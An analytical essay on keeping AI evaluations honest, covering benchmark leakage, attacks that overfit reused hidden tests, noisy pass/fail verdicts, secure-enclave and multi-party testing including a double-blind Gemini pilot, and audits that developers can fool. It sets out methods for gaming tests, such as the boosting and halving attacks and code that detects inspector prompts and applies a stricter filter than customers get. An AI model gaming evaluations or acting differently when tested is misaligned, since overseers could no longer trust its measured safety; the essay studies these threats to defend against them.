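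The evidence from 2026 is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and a question, and kept writing after it had answered. Another test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, ignoring case and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, which contains programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

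When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. On HumanEval, its score fell from 100% to 3.7%. This adjustment understates ERNIE's ability, since it could surely have solved some of the leaked items unaided.

ERNIE reproduced some HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This suggests that the benchmark file itself was in the training data, but doesn't show who put it there or whether they knew. HumanEval is public, so a developer could pick it up by accident, though the much lower figure for DeepSeek suggests that a careful developer can keep most of it out. Accidental and deliberate contamination inflate the score by the same amount, and both leave the inspector needing a new test, but intent matters for deciding whether to punish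 the developer.

An inspector could plant a different distinctive error in each developer's copy of the test. If a later model reproduced one of these errors, the inspector would know which copy had leaked. If no model did, that would prove little, because a model can learn from a question without reproducing it.

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent public test of software repair, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Many of the test cases that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, a fault that secrecy would not have fixed.

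Developers can also train for a test without seeing its hidden questions, by using large numbers of similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a possible case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved far more over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

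MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety test for chatbots called AILuminate. It gives developers a set of practice prompts, then grades their chatbots on hidden ones. A chatbot that had only memorised safe replies to the practice prompts should do noticeably worse on the hidden set. If training on the practice prompts makes a chatbot safer on hidden prompts of the same kind, the test has served part of its purpose. In a reasoning test, the same preparation makes the score harder to interpret. When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the first grading sends the hidden prompts there, and they stay secret afterwards only if the developer keeps its promises.

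## A secret test used many times, and what its scores give away

An inspector would not need promises of confidentiality if the developer's computers never held the questions in readable form. Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed such a test in 2018 and compared it with two simpler ways of stopping developers from fitting their models to a test.

The simplest is a fresh one-time test for every model, which means paying for a complete set of new items each time.

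The inspector can also hold one sitting a year and give every developer the same items, as the SAT does. The inspector then needs about 15,800 items, rather than a million, to give 100 models at once the same assurance that 10,000 items gave for one model in the earlier example. But a company that repairs a fault the week after a sitting can't prove it until the next one, almost a year later.

The third option is to reuse test items but keep them secret. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software this way, and often keeps the images secret even after an evaluation ends, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*. But an AI developer may not want to hand over its model, so Buchsbaum and colleagues turned to secure multi-party computation.

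### Computing a score on hidden inputs

In a common form of this cryptography, three servers compute the score without any of them seeing a real input. The developer splits each number in its model into three random-looking shares and sends one to each server. To split the number 7, it might send 52, 31 and 24, which add up to 107, or 7 once the hundreds are dropped. The inspector splits its test items in the same way. The servers can add two hidden numbers by adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. At the end, they combine only their shares of the score.

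In the loan experiment, a lender's model stood in for the developer's model, and a customer's finances stood in for the inspector's test. The protocol keeps both inputs secret if at most one of the three servers is corrupt, even if that server doesn't follow it. The computation took 15.4 seconds, and the servers spent 13.5 of those interacting with each other. If that was the time for one customer, as the scenario suggests, running 12,000 test items one after another would take about two days for this very small model. Secure enclaves are the practical alternative for large language models.

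Even when the inputs are hidden, a developer could enter a model it doesn't intend to sell, so the inspector also needs a commitment that ties the tested model to the one in use. Both sides also still learn the result, and when a test is reused, its results start to leak information about it.

### What exact scores give away

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a hidden safety test covers nerve agents. It submits a version of its model that answers every question about nerve agents badly. If the score stays the same, the test has no such questions. If the score drops, the size of the drop shows roughly how many there are. The inspector can't tell that this version is a probe, because the cryptography hides the model.

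Developers can also raise their score without any ingenuity by submitting several variants and keeping the best. On a test of 1,000 items, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score within about 1.3 points of that. The best of 27 equally good and independent variants would score about 82.5% on average. The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which reports that Meta tested that many private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it launched Llama 4. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

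A developer gains much more by combining its submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time. Take a hidden test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer that knows nothing about the subject:

1. It submits 1,000 programs that answer by coin flip. Each program derives its flips from the text of the question, so it always gives the same answer to the same question.
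2. About half of them score 50% or better by luck. The developer keeps these and discards the rest. A kept program is right on about 50.6% of the test, on average.
3. Its final program answers each question by a majority vote of the 500 or so that it kept.

The vote adds up the small advantages, and the final program scores about 61%. On new questions it scores 50%, because it has learned only partial information about the 4,000 hidden answers. In general, k submissions against n items raise the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For this version of the attack the gain is about 0.22 × √(k/n), which here is 0.22 × √(1,000/4,000) = 0.11.

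Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. An inspector that reports whole percentages therefore reveals almost as much as one that reports five decimal places.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) adapted the attack to language models. Each of their submissions was a router, a program that sends every question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. They simulated thousands of submissions on four public benchmarks and let the attacker see a score only when it set a new overall record. The final router still came first on the reused items in nearly half of the trials, averaged over the benchmarks, but never on items held back for checking.

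### Finding the pass mark by halving

An inspector who reports only "pass" or "fail" conceals a good deal, but a developer that can tune one quantity can still find the threshold quickly. The quantity might be the strictness of a filter for dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer first submits the model with the filter at 0.5. If the model passes, the threshold lies in the lower half and the developer tries 0.25. If the model fails, the developer tries 0.75. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so ten verdicts narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale.

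The developer can then sell the system with the laxest filter that passes. If the test measures exactly what the rule is meant to control, this is compliance at the legal minimum. The more serious leak comes once the developer has a model right at the threshold, because it can spoil the model's answers on one topic and see whether the verdict flips, which shows whether the test covers that topic. Allouah and Duchi use a similar halving to prove that, on a test with many criteria, naming only the best model can leak about as much in the worst case as publishing scores.

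### Noisy verdicts and Theorem 1

Buchsbaum and colleagues respond by making the verdict slightly random. They adapt a technique from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics used to limit how much a published result can depend on any single record. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) had already used the same theory to let analysts repeatedly check hypotheses against held-out data.

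Their mechanism, called Threshold, adds up the model's scores on the n items, each between 0 and 1. It then adds a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive, and passes the model if the total exceeds nρ, where ρ is the pass mark. (The printed algorithm compares the total with ρ, which must be a misprint.) This noise blurs the boundary between pass and fail that the halving search looks for. It also ensures that replacing one test item would barely change the odds of any sequence of verdicts. A model built from those verdicts therefore can't depend much on any particular item, and the old items remain nearly as good as new ones for judging it.

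The noise has to grow with the number of verdicts, k, because a developer could submit the same model k times and average the results. Averaging would shrink the effect of the noise by a factor of √k, so the inspector has to make the noise √k times larger. The total score runs from 0 to n, so the noise as a share of that range is proportional to √k/n, which stays constant if k grows in proportion to n². Theorem 1 shows that an inspector can use n items to judge on the order of n²/(log n)² models, even when the developer designs each model in light of all earlier verdicts.

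The theorem has two parameters, α for the margin and β for the risk. With probability at least 1 − 2β, every model whose true score is at least ρ + 2α passes and every model at or below ρ − 2α fails. The number of items follows from

ε = α/13, β = (8δ/ε⁵) · (ln(8/δ))² · ln(2/ε), n = (2/ε²) · ln(8/δ).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, ε is about 0.0077, and solving the middle equation gives δ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The last formula becomes 33,800 × 40.6, or about 1.37 million items. By comparison, the official version of AILuminate, the chatbot safety test, has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. Even with 1.37 million items, the guarantee is rather loose. If the pass mark is 70%, the theorem guarantees a pass only for models whose true score is 90% or more and a fail only for those at 50% or less, and there is up to a 10% chance that some of these models get the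 wrong result.

A set of 1.37 million items also cannot judge 1.37 million squared models, because "order of n²" describes how capacity grows and leaves out a constant, which is very small. The proof relies on an explicit inequality from the differential privacy literature, which covers two models with these values. Covering 1,000 would take about 100 million items. With only 1.37 million, the noise needed for 1,000 verdicts would have a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, making the verdicts close to useless. Buchsbaum and colleagues mention that the items would last longer if most models failed. They did not run Threshold in their experiment.

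### How many attempts a test can bear

These pessimistic numbers come from a worst-case proof with generous constants. A simpler argument gives much better results for tests of realistic size. It comes from the proof behind Blum and Hardt's own remedy, a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set step and otherwise repeats the old score. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the published score can rise only a limited number of times, which limits the number of possible feedback histories. The error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root.

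The same counting works for plain verdicts without any noise. A developer's first model can't depend on the test. Its second can depend on one verdict, so there are two possible second models, then four possible third models, and so on. Over k verdicts there are at most 2^k − 1 models that the developer could ever submit, and its strategy fixed all of them before the test began. The usual bound for an independent model applies to each one, so the chance of any serious error is at most

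(2^k − 1) · e^(−2nm²),

where m is the margin, the distance from the pass mark beyond which a wrong verdict counts as serious. For 1,000 verdicts with the margin and risk of the worked example (m = 0.2 and 10%), about 8,700 items are enough. Threshold's guarantee would need fewer items than this only after more than a trillion verdicts.

A margin of 20 points is too wide for most safety rules. With 12,000 items and a margin of two points, the formula allows ten verdicts at a risk of about 7%. The inspector can allow many more attempts by ending the test at the first pass. A developer still being tested after 50 attempts then knows only that all 50 failed, so there is just one possible next model, and the same 12,000 items allow 1,000 attempts at the same 7% risk. Ending at the first pass also hinders the halving search, which needs passes as well as fails. With ten attempts, the developer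 could locate the threshold only to within about a tenth of the range. If the inspector allows ten passes among the 1,000 attempts, perhaps to cover later models, it needs about 70,000 items.

All of this assumes that the inspector counts every attempt. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Buchsbaum and colleagues note that developers could also pool their results. A limit therefore has to cover subsidiaries and partners, and ideally everyone who takes the test.

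Ordinary reuse of a test seems to do less damage than it could in theory. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. I would not expect that to hold for a company whose product launch depends on the result.

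 Such a company has every reason to run the attack.

### Retiring items and explaining failures

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, addressed this problem in guidance issued in 2012 and updated in 2022. It discourages makers of software that marks possible abnormalities in scans from testing new versions on cases they have already used. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases anyway should draw them at random from a growing database, set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each one, and retire cases from outdated equipment. It should also log every access and show its algorithm developers only summary results. The FDA asks for separate scores on reused and never-used cases. If the software does clearly better on the reused ones, the manufacturer has probably tuned it to them, though small subsets make the comparison imprecise.

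Retiring items requires a supply of replacements. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, keeps 672 items in reserve in case its hidden set leaks. MLCommons (2026) is building a system that retires AILuminate prompts when they stop distinguishing between chatbots, then checks that the remaining set still covers all 12 hazard categories. The system needs a steady supply of qualified writers and reviewers. The drawback for an honest developer is that its score may change because the test changed. Careful sampling can keep this effect small. On *NitiBench+*, 13 models' scores on the hidden set differed by at most 0.16 points from their scores on a published set drawn to resemble it.

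When inspectors limit attempts and report only pass or fail, an honest developer has more trouble fixing its system. If its chatbot fails because it mishandles questions about self-harm, the developer learns neither the topic nor how far the chatbot fell short, and it may use up several of its ten verdicts repairing the wrong thing.

Scores by topic would help, but they reveal far more about the test than a single total does. When Allouah and Duchi let their attacker see task-by-task results for any router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the share of false winners rose from 48.5% to 95.2%. They also prove that with a single overall score, the number of test items needed for reliable reuse grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough separate criteria, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and the number of criteria needed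 for this to happen is proportional only to the logarithm.

A practice set avoids most of this conflict. MLCommons gives developers 12,000 practice prompts per language, which they can run on their own machines as often as they like. It says the results should broadly match those of the official test. Developers can examine every failure on the practice set without using up any hidden items. The practice set doesn't help when a model passes it but fails the hidden test, which is when an honest developer most needs an explanation and a dishonest one has most to gain from it.

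In that case the inspector could choose 500 of the 12,000 items at random before the test, show them to the developer afterwards with the model's answers, and then retire them. A model that fails 5% of the time would give the developer about 25 failures to study. The inspector should choose the items before it sees the results, because if it disclosed and retired only the items the model got wrong, the remaining test would contain only items the model had already answered correctly.

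## The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed an enclave test using no secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's private tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU (the kind of chip that runs large AI models) with an enclave mode.

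With everyone on one call, the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on the code and approving it. Both sides could read all of the code, and the researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but few developers would accept it for an unreleased model.

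*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares enclaves with four other ways of testing a model on private questions. The inspector has to trust the developer in an API test, while everyone else has to trust the inspector if the test runs on the inspector's own machines. Both sides can also hand their secrets to a trusted third party. Secure multi-party computation needs no such party, but the version in *TRUCE* assumes that everyone knows the model's architecture and follows the protocol. It is also slow. On Llama 2, a public model with seven billion weights, it took 12.3 seconds per question, against 0.0530 seconds on a third party's ordinary GPU and 0.0535 on the same GPU in enclave mode. A test of 5,153 questions would therefore take under five minutes in the enclave and about 17 and a half hours with multi-party computation, during which the two machines would exchange about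 199 terabytes.

### A test with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are proprietary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test double-blind because the inspectors could not see the weights and Google could not see the inspectors' prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Everyone who wrote these two papers comes from an organisation that took part.

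Two inspectors tested the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test for chatbots. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working groups that had defined the hazards. If the prompts had leaked, MLCommons would have lost some of its cleanest test material. Google's alternative was to hand over the model's weights, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator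 a readable copy of a frontier model just to protect a benchmark.

The test ran on a single virtual machine in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave product. An Intel processor encrypted the machine's main memory, and an H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of its own memory ran the model. OpenMined's program PySyft managed the exchange. MLCommons had already used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models.

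The technical paper reports that the procedure worked. It gives no test scores, number of prompts or running time, so readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is. It states that encryption takes less than 5% of computing time, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. The figure is still plausible, since Rajore and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% for Llama 2. They measured 18% for BERT, a much smaller model, but this was only a quarter of a millisecond per sample. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review, as it was in 2024.

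### The protocol step by step

Once the developer and the inspector have agreed to run a test, one of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The operating system inside has no screen, keyboard or remote login. Whoever launched it should have just one special power, which is to switch it off. (A developer could use this to stop a test before the results came out, though the inspector would notice.)

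Both parties then ask the enclave for an attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates showing which keys belong to genuine chips. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, from the firmware up to PySyft. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints.

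Each party checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that every fingerprint matches the software it expects. It also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a fresh encryption key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. A party that uses this key to secure its connection knows that its data is going to the software it has just checked. One enclave can therefore protect both the weights the developer sends and the prompts the inspector sends, and neither party has to rely on the other's check.

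A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to, so the protocol uses reproducible builds, in which the same public source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. The inspector, or somebody it trusts, can read the source, build the file and compare fingerprints. If the operator has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

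Only the chip companies can rebuild the lowest layers, because the processor's firmware is secret. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer for these layers, but it already trusts that manufacturer to sign the attestation. All users of a given chip also get the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its secret. A mock model accepts prompts and returns text in the right format, but has none of the real weights. A mock test has invented questions. The inspector can use the mock model to write and debug its code before running it with the real one.

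Both sides then upload their real files and code. Each reviews the other's code, some of which may be blacked out, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The parties agree beforehand who will receive the results. After the run, the enclave shuts down and the keys to its memory are lost.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its own staff graded. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

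### Code that each side wants to hide

Enclaves easily solve a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. They write a short program that takes two numbers and outputs which one is larger, and both read it. After an attestation confirms that the enclave is running this program, they enter their bank balances. The program can be public because only the balances are secret.

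In an AI test, some of the code is secret too. The inference code, which runs the model, contains engineering that a developer doesn't want competitors to see. The inspector's code may reveal how the inspector grades answers. But each side has good reason to read the other's code. Unread inference code might send a copy of every prompt to the developer, and unread grading code might copy some of the model's weights into the results. Attestation doesn't help with this, because it confirms that a particular program is running even if that program is malicious.

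Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only harmless operations. Inference code is mostly arithmetic on big tables of numbers, and developers can write it with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The trade secret is how they combine those functions. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed allow-list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere that something else would send it from, so no combination of them can either.

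I think this argument is sound, provided the checker catches every function call. RestrictedPython, another tool that limits programs to a safe subset of Python, generally blocks any library its user has not explicitly allowed, because much of Python's power comes from its libraries. Automated checking also matters because human reviewers can miss things. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code without adequate isolation; the pilot used the later 0.10 series.

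Even with a perfect checker, secrets can leak through the results. Hidden arithmetic can't open a network connection, but it can influence what the enclave releases at the end. The risk depends on the size of the secret. A one-megabyte result file can hold 500,000 weights stored at 16 bits each, which is 0.005% of a model with ten billion weights. The same file could hold an entire test of 1,000 prompts, each 200 characters long, five times over. The developer can therefore let a fairly large file go to the inspector, but the inspector should let almost nothing go back to the developer. A score between 0 and 100%, given to one decimal place, carries about ten bits. Releasing one such score is safe enough, but the leaked information adds up over repeated scores, as the attacks on reusable tests show.

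Whoever runs the machine can also measure how long a computation takes, so hidden code could in principle signal something about the prompts by running slower on some than on others. The paper on the 2024 pilot raised a related concern about large clusters, where the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal details of the model. The Gemini test avoided that problem by using one GPU. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 such GPUs, and Trask and colleagues want to use clusters next.

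The allow-list also doesn't ensure that a developer submits the same model it sells. Hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic could recognise dangerous prompts and apply a stricter filter than customers get, much as Volkswagen's software switched to a clean mode. The published protocol has no step to verify that the model in the enclave is the one on sale. An inspector could send some public practice prompts to both the enclave and the ordinary API and compare the answers. This would use up no secret questions, but it would miss a filter that reacts only to prompts unlike the public ones.

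### What the inspectors had to trust Google with

The pilot did not fully use the allow-list. Full use would have required Google to make Gemini run on open-source functions alone, which the team judged too big an engineering job for this project. The inspectors therefore could not read or allow-list all of the code that ran the model. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

This is a serious gap, because the code that runs a model has to handle every prompt in readable form. The model server may still have been unable to leak the prompts, because it exchanged data with other programs through a channel inside the machine instead of a network connection. But the paper doesn't show that the server had no other way to send data out.

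Another weakness was that outsiders could not reproduce the builds exactly. Google publishes the source code of the Confidential Space operating system and the fingerprints to expect, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build also requires a private signing key that they don't have. An inspector can read the source, but has to trust that Google's build process produced the running system from it.

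Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The protocol is designed so that an inspector can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and check it without help. In the pilot, the inspectors instead relied on Google, whose model they were testing, to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google.

Their general case for enclaves rests on the idea that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break one. This is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the data. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* gives the example of banks that pool their records to find fraud. The product is meant to protect the banks from each other and from whoever operates the program, and the document leaves attacks on Google Cloud itself out of scope. That is reasonable for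 banks, since Google gains little from cheating them, but much less so for an inspector of Gemini, since Google would benefit from seeing the questions. Google also supplies the virtual machine's firmware, the virtual security chip that records the fingerprints and the service that checks them. Researchers have broken enclave hardware before, as Trask and colleagues noted in 2024. Some of these attacks relied on physical access to the machine, which Google has here.

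In 2025, Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test Confidential Space. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) reported only minor weaknesses. It covered a version in which a separate service run by Intel verifies the attestation, and concluded that this removes the need to trust Google implicitly. Its own threat analysis suggests a more cautious conclusion, because Intel's service compares the enclave with reference values that Google signs, and an insider who altered those values could get modified firmware accepted. The pilot didn't use Intel's service, which Google Cloud announced for its C3 machines. The pilot ran on an A3.

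An inspector also has to know what to check. Confidential Space has a debug version that allows remote login so programmers can find faults. Pey and colleagues warn that a data owner who forgets to require the production version could release secrets to the debug version, and they found no safeguard against this mistake.

Attestation can also miss things that nobody thought to fingerprint. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the enclaves that Meta built to run AI features for WhatsApp. In one case, the system read some of its settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it load other code while the attestation still looked correct. Meta's enclaves, like Google's, were supposed to keep out the company that ran them, and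 it took outside auditors with access to the system to find this flaw.

In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports a weaker claim, that Google would probably have had to cheat on purpose to see them. The evaluation was still a real improvement on an ordinary API, because it made accidental leaks into future training data, possibly the most common kind, much less likely. A deliberate leak, which nothing suggests happened, would have required somebody at Google to tamper with the model's unread code or with the attestation, and to risk exposure by a colleague or an audit log.

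Whether this is good enough depends on the inspector. The company AVERI was working with had volunteered for the test and told AVERI about the gaps. A regulator that suspects a developer of cheating, or a treaty body checking a rival state's laboratory, could not sensibly accept code it had not read and an attestation signed by the suspect. MLCommons faces a similar but smaller decision, because it can treat the prompts it lent to AVERI as still secret only if it believes that Google never saw them.

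### Moving the enclave elsewhere

The 2024 rehearsal had one advantage over the Gemini test. Neither Anthropic nor the British institute had to trust the other's computers, because the rehearsal ran in Microsoft's cloud and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a similar audit. Tinfoil (2026) describes how a laboratory would load its weights and inference software onto Tinfoil's platform, where the auditor would add its questions and code and receive only the results. Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

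A neutral host has little reason to want the inspector's questions, but it might be very interested in the model's weights, particularly if it builds AI models of its own. It would also have physical access to the machines that hold them. Moving the test to a neutral cloud would therefore shift the risk of trusting the host from the inspector to the developer. I suspect this risk, more than any technical obstacle, will keep such tests on developers' own clouds for as long as the tests are voluntary.

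A less drastic change is to leave the machines where they are and have an outside party vouch for them. Lagonsin (2026), in *DigiCert launches trust checks for Google Cloud workloads*, reported in June that DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, had begun to act as an independent root of trust for enclaves in Google's cloud. With an outside signature, Google would no longer be the only one confirming that the enclave is genuine. The signature would not let anyone read Gemini's code, and it would be most useful if the outside party also checked the reference values itself.

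### How a developer can vet a test it cannot see

Google agreed to a test that it could not read. Developers have legitimate reasons to be wary of this. Some questions may be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified, and a bad score harms the developer even if the test is flawed.

Companies have usually dealt with this by controlling what inspectors may do. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how a company builds an interface that allows only the kinds of audit the company finds acceptable. If an auditor needs anything else, the company can refuse on grounds of cost. This protects the company from good tests as well as bad ones.

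Rajore and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor check the test, without showing it to the developer. The inspector first sends a commitment to every question and answer. The auditor then picks 100 at random, and the inspector opens those. Suppose that at most 95% of the questions are sound. The chance that all 100 in the sample are sound is then no more than

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about one in 170. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the developer can be fairly confident that more than 95% of the test is good. The price is that the auditor sees 100 questions, which is less than 1% of a test the size of AILuminate.

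A dishonest inspector might show the auditor a good test and run a bad one. The enclave can prevent this by checking that the questions it receives match the commitments the auditor saw. With multi-party computation, the inspector would need to prove the match with a zero-knowledge proof. Rajore and colleagues admit that such an audit can miss problems. For instance, checking questions one at a time doesn't show whether the whole set concentrates unfairly on one subject. To check that, the auditor could run a program over the entire test inside the enclave and receive only a verdict.

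AVERI's staff graded Gemini's responses themselves after decrypting them, so the attestation could show at most which program had produced the responses, not that they had been graded fairly. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, notes more generally that attestation can let outsiders check part of an evaluation but cannot prove that the evaluation is fair or scientifically correct.

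The sampling method would work here as well. The inspector could commit to its grades along with the responses, and a neutral party could regrade a random 100 of them. People disagree about borderline answers, so a few mismatches would not mean that the inspector had cheated. The developer would learn how reliable the grades were without seeing any prompts.

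## Hiding an audit's questions among thousands of others

A developer that recognises an inspector's questions can answer them differently from its customers' questions. An inspector can try to catch this by comparing the developer's answers with answers it has collected elsewhere. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this works for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or remove a post.

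Their inspector checks whether a system treats two groups equally, using a measure called demographic parity. Let p₁ be the share of group 1 that gets a yes and p₀ the share of group 0. The gap is

d = p₁ − p₀,

and the system passes if |d| is no larger than a tolerance ε. If a bank approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points. The measure ignores whether the decisions were correct, which makes it easy to manipulate. A developer can close the gap by changing almost anybody's answer.

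The inspector also has its own set of questions, each with a correct answer (a label). A competent system should agree with most of the labels, so if the developer's answers disagree with them too often, the inspector suspects that the developer has altered its answers to look fair.

### Why the inspector's data has to be private

F is the set of models that count as fair, and H is the set that the inspector would find plausible, given its labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest developer's real model is always in H, so the inspector never accuses an honest developer of lying. They also assume that at least one model is in both F and H, since otherwise the inspector would know that the developer was unfair before asking anything.

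Their Theorem 3.2 states that a developer that knows H can always appear both fair and honest. To prove it, note that the developer knows F, because it knows how the inspector measures fairness, and knows H by assumption. It can therefore find the models in both sets, and by the second assumption there is at least one, say m. The developer answers every question as m would. The answers look fair because m is in F, and honest because m is in H. ∎

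The developer could start from its real answers and correct mistakes that widen the gap, such as wrongly rejecting applicants from the disadvantaged group. This makes the answers look both fairer and more accurate. Public datasets are therefore poorly suited to this check.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then tested how much a developer could hide when it knew the questions but not the labels. They used two datasets. Models predicted attributes such as whether a person was smiling from the celebrity photographs in CelebA, and who had a job from Minnesota census records. The simulated developer tried to close the gap between men and women, or between white people and everyone else, while changing few answers. It applied four published methods for making unfair models fairer, but only to the answers it gave the inspector.

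The developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Honest models disagreed with the labels on roughly 10% to 20% of the questions, so the inspector had to tolerate many errors. If the two groups are the same size, the developer can close a 10-point gap by changing only 5% of the answers.

The researchers also varied the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a developer could hide shrank to zero only in the smiling task. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the inspector can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the inspector asked. With more questions, an inspector can measure the disagreement more precisely, but still has to accept the same amount from an honest developer. A developer can also change the answers its model was least sure of. If the model was right on only half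 of those, the changes correct about as many mistakes as they introduce.

Private labels may not help at all if the labels themselves show no gap. In the paper's geometric model, removing the gap from the developer's answers then never moves them further from the labels, so the chance of detection is zero. (The general formula for that chance has a sign error, which doesn't affect this case.)

A developer could change its model after an audit but keep its answers to the audited questions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions protects the inspector against this better than random sampling.

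### The R²esPIR protocol

Random sampling would be more useful if the developer never found out which questions were in the sample. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a protocol for this called R²esPIR. They cite Meta's clean-up of Japanese regulators' searches as an example of what they want to prevent. With 2,000 loan applications, it would work as follows:

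1. The inspector and the developer agree on the list of 2,000 applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The developer runs its system on the whole list and sends the inspector a commitment to all 2,000 answers.
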